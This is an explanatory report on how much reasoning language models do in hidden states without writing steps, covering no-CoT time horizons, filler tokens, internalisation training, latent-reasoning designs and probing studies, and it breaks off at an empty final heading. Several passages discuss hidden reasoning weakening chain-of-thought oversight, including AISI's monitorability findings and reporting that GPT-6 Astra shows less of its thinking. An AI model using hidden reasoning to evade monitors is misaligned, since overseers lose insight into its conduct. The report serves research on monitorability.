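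Theory doesn't yet establish how hard a task must be before a model needs to write out steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a theorem that a transformer must fail at a task of depth L in one pass if H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)). Here H is the number of attention heads, d the length of the vectors each head uses, p the number of bits per number and n the length of the input. With 32 heads, vectors of length 128 and 16 bits, the left side is 65,536. Even at depth 1, the input would have to be about 10⁷⁷ tokens long before the theorem guaranteed failure. The paper uses the theorem only as motivation, and proposes that a similar limit applies at practical lengths. Finding that limit for a given model requires experiments, and Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to need written steps as models learn to do more in their hidden states.

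## How much reasoning can a model do without writing it down?

Researchers can find that limit by forbidding written steps and making the problems harder until the model fails. In 2024, one of the best models with public weights could do four additions and subtractions in a row about two-thirds of the time. By late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could immediately answer maths problems that would take a strong student about half an hour. Many models do a little better if they first process meaningless text. Researchers have trained and redesigned models to do more of their reasoning in hidden states.

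### Sums without working

The 2024 result comes from *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (Yu, 2024). Yu gave Qwen2.5-72B problems like this one: E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, B = C + 5, A = B − 1. What is A? The prompt ended in "A=", so the model had to give the number straight away. Yu counts reading the 8 as a step and calls this a five-step problem, but it needs only four calculations.

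Even a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved nearly all such problems when it wrote out the steps. The table shows how often the 72-billion-parameter model answered correctly without writing them out.

| Form of the problem | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8% | 83.2% | 65.2% |
| Lines in reverse order | 89.0% | 41.9% | 14.9% |
| All values divided by 10 | 90.1% | 80.5% | 59.1% |

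In the original problems, the values ranged from 0 to 19 and were all equally common, so a random guess would be right 5% of the time.

Yu then trained probes on the hidden states at the last token of the prompt to see whether the model had worked out the intermediate values (3, 5 and 10 in the example). In the later layers, the probes could detect the 8 and the final 9, but they could hardly detect the intermediate values, especially in the longer problems. Yu concludes that the model doesn't really reason in steps and may rely on experience to guess the answer.

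The model seems unlikely to have guessed, because the numbers were random and it was right 13 times as often as chance. The missing values may have been at earlier positions, since Yu probed only the last token. The model processes the lines in order, so it can calculate D at the second line, C at the third and B at the fourth, and keep each value at that line's position. It would then need only A at the last token.

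The reversed problems fit the explanation that the model calculates as it reads. When "A = B − 1" comes first and "E = 8" comes last, it can't do this, and accuracy on five-step problems fell to 14.9%. The model might instead have added up 8 − 5 + 2 + 5 − 1 all at once, without computing the values in between, but then the order of the lines should have mattered less. Probes at the end of each line could distinguish these explanations.

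### Hidden reasoning in human minutes

Counting operations works only for problems made of similar steps. To compare different kinds of task, researchers use the time a person would need. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does this for 43 benchmarks from different fields. A model's 50% no-CoT time horizon is the typical human working time for tasks that the model gets right half the time when it has no chain of thought. Researchers calculate it as follows:

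1. Estimate how long a person typically takes over each task.
2. Have the model answer every task at once, and record which answers are right.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. Find the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can have this form:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 minutes and b is 1, the model solves 80% of one-minute tasks, 50% of four-minute tasks and 20% of 16-minute tasks.

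Redwood's project extends earlier work by its researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who used only maths problems. In December 2025 he put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 3.5 minutes and estimated that the horizon was doubling every nine months. For the human times, he used Opus 4.5's own estimates of how long a typical entrant in the AIME competition would take on each problem, rather than timing people.

The time a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how many steps a model has to do one after another. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by hand takes a few minutes, but much of that time goes on 16 small multiplications that don't depend on each other, so a transformer can do them in parallel. A person can follow a chain of twenty simple instructions in under a minute, even when each one needs the result of the last. The number of layers limits how long a chain of this kind a model can follow without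 writing it down. The same model can therefore have very different horizons on different kinds of task.

### About half an hour for GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models before their release, estimated GPT-6 Astra's horizon on maths at about 30 minutes. In OpenAI's system card, the safety document published with the model, AISI warned that contamination (test problems, or close copies of them, in the training data) may have inflated this figure. AISI also had little time for the tests.

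Contamination is a bigger worry in tests of hidden reasoning than in an ordinary maths test. A model can recall an answer in a single pass, so recalling the answer to a problem it has seen before would look like half an hour of hidden reasoning.

In December AISI published a longer study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. In it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, gives AISI's figures for maths without written steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take students who do well in maths competitions about 40 minutes. The highest figure for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. These figures are estimates of how hard the problems are, so the gap between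 30 and 40 minutes probably means little, but a jump from 6 minutes to either is large. At Greenblatt's rate, 3.5 minutes in late 2025 would have grown to only 7 or 8 by September 2026, when OpenAI released the model.

Some of the researchers behind Redwood's benchmarks have made a separate estimate that doesn't depend on maths alone. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. From data up to April 2026, the same team had forecast that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Even the low end of the new estimate is above 7 minutes.

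The range is wide because the tests have become too easy. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the model scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks used, whereas GPT-5.5 had saturated four. Researchers need failures to locate the midpoint of the sigmoid, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take people 10 minutes and a model solves 80% of them, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the odds halve each time the tasks double in length, they reach 1 to 1 at 40 minutes. If they fall to a quarter with each doubling, they get there at 20 minutes. Because the suite has no tasks longer than 10 minutes, the researchers have to extrapolate.

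GPT-6 Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that need serial reasoning, such as the ARC-AGI visual puzzles and chains of look-ups where each result leads to the next. Answers to these tasks are harder to memorise than answers to well-known competition problems, so contamination probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

A model that answers without written steps may still use more than one forward pass. An eight-digit product usually takes several tokens, and the model runs a new forward pass for each, so it can use the digits it has already written to work out the rest.

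### Counting to 100 before answering

Filler tokens give a model more positions to compute on without giving it any information. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from rows of dots, and a study the following year found a benefit only in models trained to use them. Greenblatt later found that recent models benefit without such training. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested for this benefit in 13 models with 17 kinds of filler, including counting, Fibonacci numbers, animal names, the word "pause" and random characters.

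Their tasks included multiplying two four-digit numbers and evaluating a nested expression with five to seven operations, in the style of ((1 + 3) − (15 mod 7)) × 2. The prompt contained ten examples, each with a question, the filler and the bare answer. The researchers then added a new question, the filler and "Answer:", and let the model continue. The filler was identical for every question, so it couldn't contain any part of a solution.

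The table shows accuracy without filler and with the numbers 1 to 100 as filler, for the ten models whose developers let the researchers write the start of the answer.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, counting | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
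| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | 22.8% | 92.0% | 95.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% | 12.6% | 31.5% | 35.8% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | 16.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

Each score has a standard error of up to about 1.6 percentage points, so the small changes may be due to chance, but the gains for Opus 4.5 are much too large to be. Only the Claude and Gemini models in the table clearly improved on arithmetic. More models improved on multiplication.

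Claude Opus 4.6's apparent gain on arithmetic, from 61.7% to 91.7%, is far larger but unreliable. The researchers couldn't write the start of its answer, and when it produced its own filler, it wrote out its reasoning about 90% of the time. They discarded those answers, and the remaining problems were probably easier than average. Discarding answers in this way can raise a score substantially. Opus 4.5 scored 67.4% on arithmetic when it was free to write out its reasoning and the researchers discarded the answers in which it did, but only 57% to 58% when they prevented it from doing so.

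GPT-5.5 solved 99.8% of the arithmetic problems and 98.5% of the multiplications without filler, so filler could hardly improve its scores. The same selection may have raised those scores, because the researchers couldn't write the start of GPT-5.5's answers either. Even so, the differences between models are much larger than the effect of filler on any of them.

The choice of filler also matters, and the best one depends on the model. Almost every kind helped Opus 4.5, counting most of all, and none harmed it. In Qwen3-235B, the fillers that helped multiplication most when the prompt had no worked examples tended to do worst when it had ten, and vice versa. Using animal names as filler reduced Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from 90.6% to zero. The model wrote very long answers instead of short ones, so the filler had changed its behaviour as well as its calculations.

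Baherwani and colleagues also tried to train Qwen3-235B to make better use of filler. During reinforcement learning on multiplication, the model came to use a few kinds more than others, such as colours, fruits and the "alpha, bravo, charlie" alphabet. But neither reinforcement learning nor supervised training produced a benefit that lasted when they tested the trained model.

### What happens at the filler positions

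Filler adds positions but no depth, so it can't help a model do a longer chain of dependent calculations. It might let a model work on separate brackets at separate positions, or do the same uncertain sum several times. To find out what the extra positions do, Baherwani and colleagues looked inside Qwen3-235B on a third task, counting the variables in a piece of code. Animal names used as filler helped a lot on this task, while Fibonacci numbers helped only a little.

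The first experiment used activation patching, copying hidden states from filler made of animal names into runs where the filler was Fibonacci numbers. Copying them at layers 0 to 30 recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy. Copying at layer 50 recovered 54%, and from layer 70 onwards it slightly reduced accuracy. Copying the state at a single position recovered none of the difference, so the benefit must be spread over the filler.

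The researchers infer that the benefit arises in the early layers, but the high early figures don't show that. Hidden states at layer 0 contain little beyond the words themselves, so copying them is much like replacing one list of words with another. The decline is more informative, because it suggests that the answer position draws on the filler mainly between layers 30 and 70 and that later changes to the filler come too late to help.

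Early positions in the filler also mattered more than late ones. Fifty tokens of animal names followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers did nearly as well as animal names alone. The opposite order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone.

The researchers then averaged the hidden states over the whole filler and trained probes to predict the answer from them. At layer 75, the probe was right 70.0% of the time when the filler was animal names, 54.7% when it was Fibonacci numbers, and 56.0% when there was no filler. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The states over the animal names therefore contained information about the particular question, although the probe results can't show that the model used it.

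A masking test, however, suggests that filler can raise scores without giving the model extra room to work on the question. The test stops the filler positions from attending to chosen parts of the text. On multiplication with no worked examples, Qwen3-235B scored 57.3% without filler and 60.9% with counting as filler. It still scored 60.7% when the filler positions couldn't attend to anything before the filler. Nearly all of the gain remained even though those positions had no access to the question and so couldn't have calculated anything about it.

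Filler must therefore sometimes help in another way. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that it may change how the model distributes its attention, or that the answer's new position in the text may matter. So higher accuracy with filler doesn't by itself show that a model is doing extra hidden work on the question.

The more detailed masking tests are too noisy to support firm conclusions. Four runs of the same unmasked condition scored between 47.2% and 50.8%, and most of the masks changed accuracy by less than that 3.6-point spread. The probes and masks also used different tasks, so Qwen3-235B may use filler to work on the question when it counts variables but not when it multiplies.

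Opus 4.5 gained much more from filler. Its hidden states aren't public, but one prompting test compared filler placed before and after the question. With the word "pause" as filler, it scored 80.7% on multiplication when the filler came after the question, 73.4% when it came before, and 71.8% without filler. On arithmetic, the scores were 52.5%, 44.2% and 45.8%, in the same order. A model attends only backwards, so positions before the question can't contain any work on it. The results are therefore consistent with Opus 4.5 using the extra positions to work on the question, though moving the filler also changes the distance between the question and the answer.

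### Training away the written steps

Ordinary training leaves a model to develop hidden reasoning by itself, but some researchers have trained models to do internally the reasoning they had learned to write out. In 2023, Deng and colleagues did this by distillation, in which one model learns from another. A teacher model wrote out its steps, and a student model learned to produce the answer from the teacher's hidden states. A third model, the emulator, learned to predict those states from the question alone. The emulator and the student could then answer new questions together without writing any steps.

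A year later, Deng, Choi and Shieber replaced this with a simpler method, stepwise internalisation:

1. Train a model on problems with full written solutions.
2. Delete a few tokens from the start of every solution and continue training.
3. Repeat until only the answers remain.

At each stage, the model only has to make up for a small missing piece, which is much easier than learning to skip the whole solution at once. A model the size of the smallest GPT-2 learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy, while ordinary training on answers alone failed beyond four digits. The larger Mistral 7B solved over half of the GSM8K problems without writing any steps. These results were striking in 2024, though much larger models can now solve such problems without special training.

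Yu gave the chain-of-letters problems to the Mistral model trained in this way and found the hidden steps that had been missing in Qwen2.5-72B. At the last token, the probes could decode the first value, then the second in later layers, then the third. Each value began to appear once the previous one was well established.

The number of layers limited how many steps the model could do. The second value began to rise sharply at layer 20 of 32 in three-step problems and at layer 23 in four-step problems. In five-step problems, the model ran out of layers before it could calculate the last two values. Its accuracy fell from 78.2% on three steps to 31.9% on four and 4.8% on five, which is no better than guessing.

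The method the Mistral model had learned was also very sensitive to format. Its accuracy on three-step problems fell to 13.7% when the lines were reversed and to 10.0% when all the values were divided by ten. Qwen2.5-72B stayed at about 90% under the same changes. Yu treats this as a contrast between a trained model and a prompted one, but Qwen2.5-72B is also ten times larger, and the Mistral model was trained on GSM8K rather than on lists of equations. Still, a model can clearly calculate in orderly hidden steps but fail when the problem looks different.

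### Feeding hidden states back

A model that has internalised its reasoning must still fit the whole calculation into its layers. Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), a latent-reasoning design presented by Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues in 2024, avoids this limit. Instead of choosing a word, the model feeds its last hidden state back in as input. After a few such steps, it returns to ordinary text and gives the answer.

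Coconut's training gradually replaces written steps with hidden ones, much as in stepwise internalisation. On GSM8K, a small GPT-2 model solved about 34% of problems with Coconut, compared with 43% when it wrote its steps and 17% when it answered directly. On a logic task that required a search through many possible links, accuracy was 97% with Coconut and 78% with written steps. The designers suggest that a hidden state can keep several options open, whereas a written word commits the model to one. However, training is slow because Coconut has to compute its hidden steps one after another, while an ordinary transformer learns from all the positions in a text at the same time.

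Looping, also called recurrent depth, goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. Raschka describes a 2025 research model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two initial layers, four that it repeats and two final ones. Its developers varied the number of loops at random during training so that users could choose the number later. With 32 loops, a token passes through 132 layers, counting repeats. The model can also stop early when another loop hardly changes its prediction of the next token.

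Performance on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a passage, largely levelled off after about eight loops, but performance on GSM8K and programming problems kept improving with more. Another 2025 study found that looping improved a model's multi-step maths but barely changed how much information it could memorise. Boppana and colleagues found the same division between questions that test recall and questions that need several steps.

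More hidden computation doesn't necessarily shorten the chain of thought. Raschka also describes the full-bandwidth transformer, a design from August 2026 that combines the last hidden state with each newly written token. With this design, a model with a billion parameters wrote shorter solutions to MATH problems and was at least as accurate. The difference disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

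Several models with public weights use looping, so anyone can check how much depth it adds. They include Nanbeige 4.2 and ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking, which runs 48 layers four times. Much less information is public about the leading commercial models. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* first reported that a new technique had improved GPT-6 Astra and would make less of its thinking visible.

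Raschka thinks the model very likely uses some form of looping, but notes that the reporting is unverified. OpenAI's statement that the depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's doesn't show whether the model loops, because it would also be true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers. If OpenAI's figure is right, a model with as many layers as GPT-4 could run them all twice, as Nanbeige does, but couldn't approach the 32 or 64 loops of the 2025 research model. Raschka attributes most of the model's success to better training methods and data.

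## What does training on maths and reasoning data change inside the model?

A model that scores higher after maths training may have changed in one of three ways. It may have gained a hidden skill, such as computing 7 × 8 − 20 in one pass when it previously had to write down 56 first. It may have learned a new use for a representation it already had. For example, its hidden states might already have encoded which lines were doubtful, and training might have taught it to recheck those lines. Or it may have learned a shortcut that works on problems like those in training but fails on others.

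Researchers can't tell these apart by test scores alone, but they can control exactly what a model trains on, compare its hidden states with those of the model it came from, or alter a problem so that a shortcut fails. The clearest results come from small models trained from scratch on artificial problems.

### How much data a hidden skill needs

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained the smallest GPT-2 on invented facts, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on questions that combine them. "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" takes two look-ups, or hops, because the model has to find Robert and then Robert's teacher. The model had to answer immediately, and the researchers tested it only on questions it hadn't seen.

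The table shows results for the larger of the two datasets, which had 500 people and 20 kinds of relation. A model counted as successful if it answered more than 80% of the test questions correctly.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

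Accuracy on four-hop questions jumped from 6.3% when the model trained on a million of them to 100% when it trained on two million. Yao and colleagues describe the growth in the data needed as exponential, which is plausible but rests on three points. They also didn't try fewer than 20,000 two-hop questions, so the first increase may be steeper than the table suggests. The falling share in the last column shows that the model didn't only memorise answers but learned a method that also worked on the millions of four-hop questions it hadn't seen.

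They attribute the need for more training questions to the number of possible combinations, not the number of facts in each question. When every four-hop question used the same first two relations, 20,000 questions were enough. But fixing those relations also shortens the task, because each starting person then always leads to the same person two hops later, and the model can store that as a single fact. The number of possible questions also drops to 40,000, the same as for two hops, so the test doesn't cleanly separate the two explanations.

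Even after pretraining on ordinary text, GPT-2 needed the same 200,000 and two million questions on this dataset. The researchers tested larger versions of GPT-2 on the smaller dataset, and these still needed far more questions for each extra hop.

### One layer after another

To see how the trained model found its answers, Yao and colleagues copied hidden states between questions that differed in only one person in the chain of look-ups. Copying had the most effect in layer 1 when the first person differed, mainly in layers 2 and 3 when the second differed, and in later layers for later people. The model was doing the look-ups in order, from earlier layers to later ones.

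A model with too few layers should therefore run out of layers before it finishes reasoning, as Yu found with the Mistral model that had learned to skip its written steps. Yao and colleagues trained models of different depths on their smaller dataset, using enough questions for a 12-layer model to succeed.

| Accuracy | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hops | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
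| 3 hops | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 hops | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

They also prove that, for some sets of relations, the number of layers L must satisfy L ≥ k / (8pdH), where k is the number of hops, p the number of bits per number, d the length of a hidden state and H the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that the starting person doesn't affect where the model attends. For a GPT-2 with 16-bit numbers, the bound requires a second layer only above about 1.2 million hops. The evidence that four hops need more layers than two hops comes from the experiments.

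### Easier questions first

A model needs much less data if it trains on a curriculum that starts with easy questions and adds harder ones. When the model learned two-hop questions first, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones, it needed only 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. Including the 132,000 easier questions, it trained on about a ninth as many questions in total.

The order of the questions made most of the difference. When the researchers mixed the same easier questions in from the beginning, the model still needed two million four-hop questions. Activation patching during training suggests that the curriculum helped because the model could first build the early look-ups in its lower layers and then add later ones above them, instead of having to build the whole chain at once.

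### Solutions that contain mistakes

Training data can also change how a model recovers from errors. Ye and colleagues tested this on iGSM, where their earlier models had trained only on perfect solutions. Before some sentences in the training solutions, a program inserted the name of a quantity that couldn't be computed yet, followed by a marker meaning "go back". The correct sentence came next.

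Models generally did better when their training solutions contained more mistakes. On problems with 23 operations, accuracy was 78% after training on perfect solutions, 84% with a 5% chance of a mistake before each sentence, 92% with a 20% chance and 94% with a 50% chance. Every model trained on the same amount of text, and mistakes make solutions longer, so the models that did best had seen fewer problems.

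Training on the inserted mistakes did not seem to teach the model to make them. When Ye and colleagues excluded the wrong names from what the model learned to predict, accuracy changed little. The mistakes were random, so any particular wrong name was still an unlikely continuation. The models also kept their solutions free of unnecessary steps.

After training on data with a 20% chance of a mistake, models corrected themselves fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Ye and colleagues take this to mean that the models mostly write correct steps. But accuracy on the 23-operation problems rose by only about 14 percentage points, and 0.3 corrections per problem would be enough to produce that gain. The figures don't show how much of the gain came from making fewer mistakes and how much from correcting them.

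Adding this ability to a finished model was much harder. Ye and colleagues tried LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Training on the same corrected mistakes this way gave no significant improvement, and one small version reduced accuracy on 22-operation problems from about 85% to 72%. Fine-tuning all the weights worked but took as much text as the original training, whereas detecting a mistake had needed only a small probe.

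Ye and colleagues conclude that correcting errors is a separate skill that requires large changes to the model. The results fit that conclusion, but they didn't examine the hidden states of the retrained models. Their easiest way of making the data suggests a simpler explanation for part of the gain. They took a later step from the same solution, inserted it too early as a fake mistake, and then returned to the correct step. This worked nearly as well as using real mistakes. Such examples give the model direct practice in telling which steps can't be taken yet, and that may be much of what it learned.

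### A shortcut, and a subtraction that breaks it

Suppose a = 2 + 3, b = a − 1 and c = b + 4. A model can find c by working in steps, which gives a = 5, b = 4 and c = 8. It can also ignore the letters and add up the numbers with their signs, 2 + 3 − 1 + 4, which also gives 8.

If the middle equation is changed to b = 9 − a, the steps still give 5, 4 and 8, but adding the signed numbers gives 2 + 3 + 9 + 4 = 18. The shortcut fails because subtracting a reverses the signs of the 2 and the 3.

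In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) used such problems to find out which method a 12-layer GPT-2 learns when it has to answer without writing steps. The arithmetic was modulo 23, as in iGSM, and the training problems had up to five steps.

The result depended on the order of the equations in training. When each equation came straight after the one it relied on, the model solved every problem of up to five steps, 99% of those with six, and nearly 90% of those with seven. Subtracted variables made little difference.

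Activation patching showed that this model worked in steps. In one comparison, the researchers changed "a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5" to "a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10", which leaves d at 15. Copying hidden states between the two versions had an effect within the first two equations but little after them. When the change also altered d, the effect continued further. So after those two equations, the model was carrying forward the value of d and no longer used the numbers that produced it.

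When the researchers shuffled the equations in the training problems, the model did much worse, even on test problems with the equations in the original order. The table shows its accuracy on these original-order problems, grouped by how many equations subtracted a variable. Guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

| Steps | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 83% | 35% | – | – |
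| 4 | 100% | 33% | 8% | 12% | – |
| 5 | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

We would expect this from a model that adds up signed numbers. The model also did about equally well whatever the order of the equations in the test, which makes sense because the order doesn't change the sum.

Lin and colleagues conclude that hidden reasoning relies on shortcuts in general. Even the model trained on ordered equations never had to look up what a letter stood for, because the value it needed always came from the previous equation. But it calculated the intermediate values, so "shortcut" is a loose description of its method. The failure with shuffled equations may also depend on the training data. The main training set had only about 200,000 problems, while Yao and colleagues' model needed two million questions to learn four hops. Lin and colleagues report the same pattern with more data. However, Ye and colleagues'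 iGSM models learned to trace dependencies across shuffled sentences, although they wrote out the arithmetic.

Large models from 2024 had the same weakness. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two of the equations subtracted a variable. It did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables. In all four models tested, the order of the equations mattered less than the subtractions. One of the four was Qwen2.5-72B. Yu found that its accuracy depended heavily on order, as it would if the model calculated while reading. Qwen2.5-72B may use both methods, depending on the problem.

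### When accuracy rises and the path drops out

A model can also follow the right path early in training and lose it later. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) tracked two latent-reasoning designs through training in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*. Coconut gradually replaces written steps with hidden ones. CODI uses six hidden steps from the start and trains the model to match its own hidden states from runs in which it writes its reasoning.

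Their main test used logic puzzles called ProsQA, not maths. Each puzzle describes a network of links and asks which of two things can be reached from a starting point. The researchers changed one link so that the other answer became correct, and had a program check the result. They then counted how often a model that had solved the original puzzle switched to the new answer.

A small GPT-2 trained with Coconut improved its accuracy on the original puzzles from 72.8% to 90.6% between epochs 11 and 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Over the same period, correct answers that should have switched did so less often, with the share falling from 69.5% to 28.3%. Both changes also occurred in a model with a billion parameters. The table compares four GPT-2 models, each at the point in training where it scored best on a separate set of puzzles.

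| Training | Switched to the new correct answer |
|---|---|
| Written steps | 72.5% |
| Coconut | 16.6% |
| CODI | 3.8% |
| Answers only | 0.3% |

Late in training, the Coconut model was still 97% accurate after edits that left a puzzle's answer unchanged, but only 21% accurate after edits that reversed it. Its errors were therefore probably not just due to the edited puzzles looking unusual. It had apparently learned to choose the right answer in the original puzzles without depending on the links.

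Jin and colleagues traced the loss to the point when training removed the last written step. For three-step puzzles, the loss was largest when the third step became hidden, and keeping that step in writing for six more epochs delayed the loss by six epochs. They then trained the hidden state that replaced each step to predict the first token of that step's result. This raised the final switching rate from 10% to 30% without reducing accuracy. They tested most of these training changes with only one run each.

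They also trained Coconut models on GSM8K, but replaced all the hidden steps with random noise instead of editing the problems. As training went on, noise changed the answers more often on ordinary GSM8K questions and less often on a version that offered two possible answers. This suggests that the hidden steps came to matter more on the ordinary questions and less on the two-answer version, which was the only one where Coconut did better than written steps. The noise test can't show whether the hidden steps followed the right reasoning path. Whether the model uses that path more as its accuracy on GSM8K rises remains untested.

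### A direction the base model already had

Large reasoning models are made by training a base model further, so their new behaviour may draw on what the base model had already learned. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, where a model stops, often writing "Wait", and tries another approach. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

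1. The fine-tuned model wrote 300 solutions, and GPT-4o marked the places where it backtracked.
2. Both models read these solutions. The researchers saved the hidden states at layer 10 from about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually near the beginning of the previous sentence.
3. They calculated a steering direction for each model by subtracting its average state over the solutions from the average of these states.
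4. They added each direction to the hidden states of both models as they wrote, and counted the words "wait" and "hmm".

The direction from the base model made the fine-tuned model write these words much more often, about as often as the fine-tuned model's own direction did. Neither direction had this effect in the base model. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

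That similarity is not surprising, since fine-tuning began with the base model's weights and both models read the same text. The same push had different effects in the two models, which is more informative. Training must have changed how the model uses the signal, which was already present before fine-tuning.

It isn't clear what the direction represents. It doesn't directly make "wait" more likely as the next word, so it may represent something more general, such as doubt. It was also active in much of the text and didn't reliably predict backtracking. Ward and colleagues think it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. Random noise also produced some extra uses of "wait", though fewer. The test counts words, so it doesn't show whether the added rechecks were useful, and it covers only one pair of models.

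### Patterns over a whole solution

In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied how hidden states change from one sentence to the next. They compared four base models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with reasoning models built on them.

They took the hidden state at the end of each sentence, compressed it to a shorter list of numbers z, and fitted a statistical model that switches between a few states:

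zₜ₊₁ = Aₛzₜ + bₛ + noise

Here t is the sentence and s is the current state. Each state has its own rule (Aₛ and bₛ) for predicting the next sentence's numbers, and a table gives the chance of moving from each state to any other. Harrasse and colleagues call the states latent policy states. Some occurred mainly while the model was checking its work, and others mainly while it was giving its final answer.

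The table shows averages over four sets of questions, three of them maths. Transition structure is 0 if every next state is equally likely, and higher if the next state is easier to predict from the current one.

| Base model | States in use: base → reasoning | Chance of staying in a state | Transition structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 2.6 → 5.3 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 4.7 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
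| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.0 → 5.8 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5.3 → 5.6 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

Only transition structure rose clearly in most pairs. Persistence, the property in the paper's title, barely changed in two pairs, but the reasoning models in those pairs used about twice as many states, which gives them more chances to switch. When every model had five states, the reasoning models stayed longer in each state in all 12 comparisons across the three smaller pairs. The difference also remained on GSM8K problems that both models solved, so correct answers alone don't explain it.

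A bigger problem is that each model produced its own solutions. A reasoning model writes longer chains, with passages of calculation followed by passages of checking, and its hidden states will reflect that text. Shuffling the sentences destroyed the pattern, but this would happen whether the order came from the text or from something hidden behind it. Ward and colleagues avoided this problem by having both models read the same solutions.

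### The swap and the transplant

Harrasse and colleagues describe two tests as causal. In one, the state swap, they shuffled the state labels so that their fitted statistical model applied the wrong rule to each sentence. Its predictions became much worse, which shows that the states differ. But the test changed only this statistical model and didn't involve the language model itself, so it can't show that the language model uses these states.

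In the language-model transplant, the researchers pushed a base model's hidden state every 20 tokens towards the state its reasoning version would most likely enter next. They used problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With the pushes and eight new attempts, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 60% of these GSM8K problems at least once, and the Llama model solved 46%.

The paper compares these figures with a baseline that is zero only because the researchers picked problems the base model had failed on every attempt. A model that solves a problem one time in ten will fail it eight times in a row 43% of the time, and eight new attempts would still have a 57% chance of at least one success. Some of the gain would therefore appear without any pushes. A fair test would give the base model eight new attempts without pushes and eight more with random pushes of the same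 size. Without that test, the transplant is only weak evidence that the states affect reasoning.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

Ward and colleagues say that fine-tuning reuses what the base model has, while Harrasse and colleagues say it reorganises the model's hidden dynamics. Both can be true. The base model could already have a signal for doubt, and training could teach it to respond to that signal with several sentences of checking, which would appear as a new pattern in the order of its states.

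Harrasse and colleagues give conflicting accounts of where the structure comes from. From a training run on Llama 3.1 8B, they conclude that it is "not inherited from pretraining", but elsewhere they write that fine-tuning reorganises a scaffold already present in the base model. Their results support the second claim better. When they predicted a reasoning model's hidden states using rules fitted to its base model, the fit was on average only 25% worse than with rules fitted to the reasoning model itself. They also cite studies in which base models matched or beat their reasoning versions when both could make many attempts, which suggests that much of the ability was present before fine-tuning.

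### The same model before and after maths training

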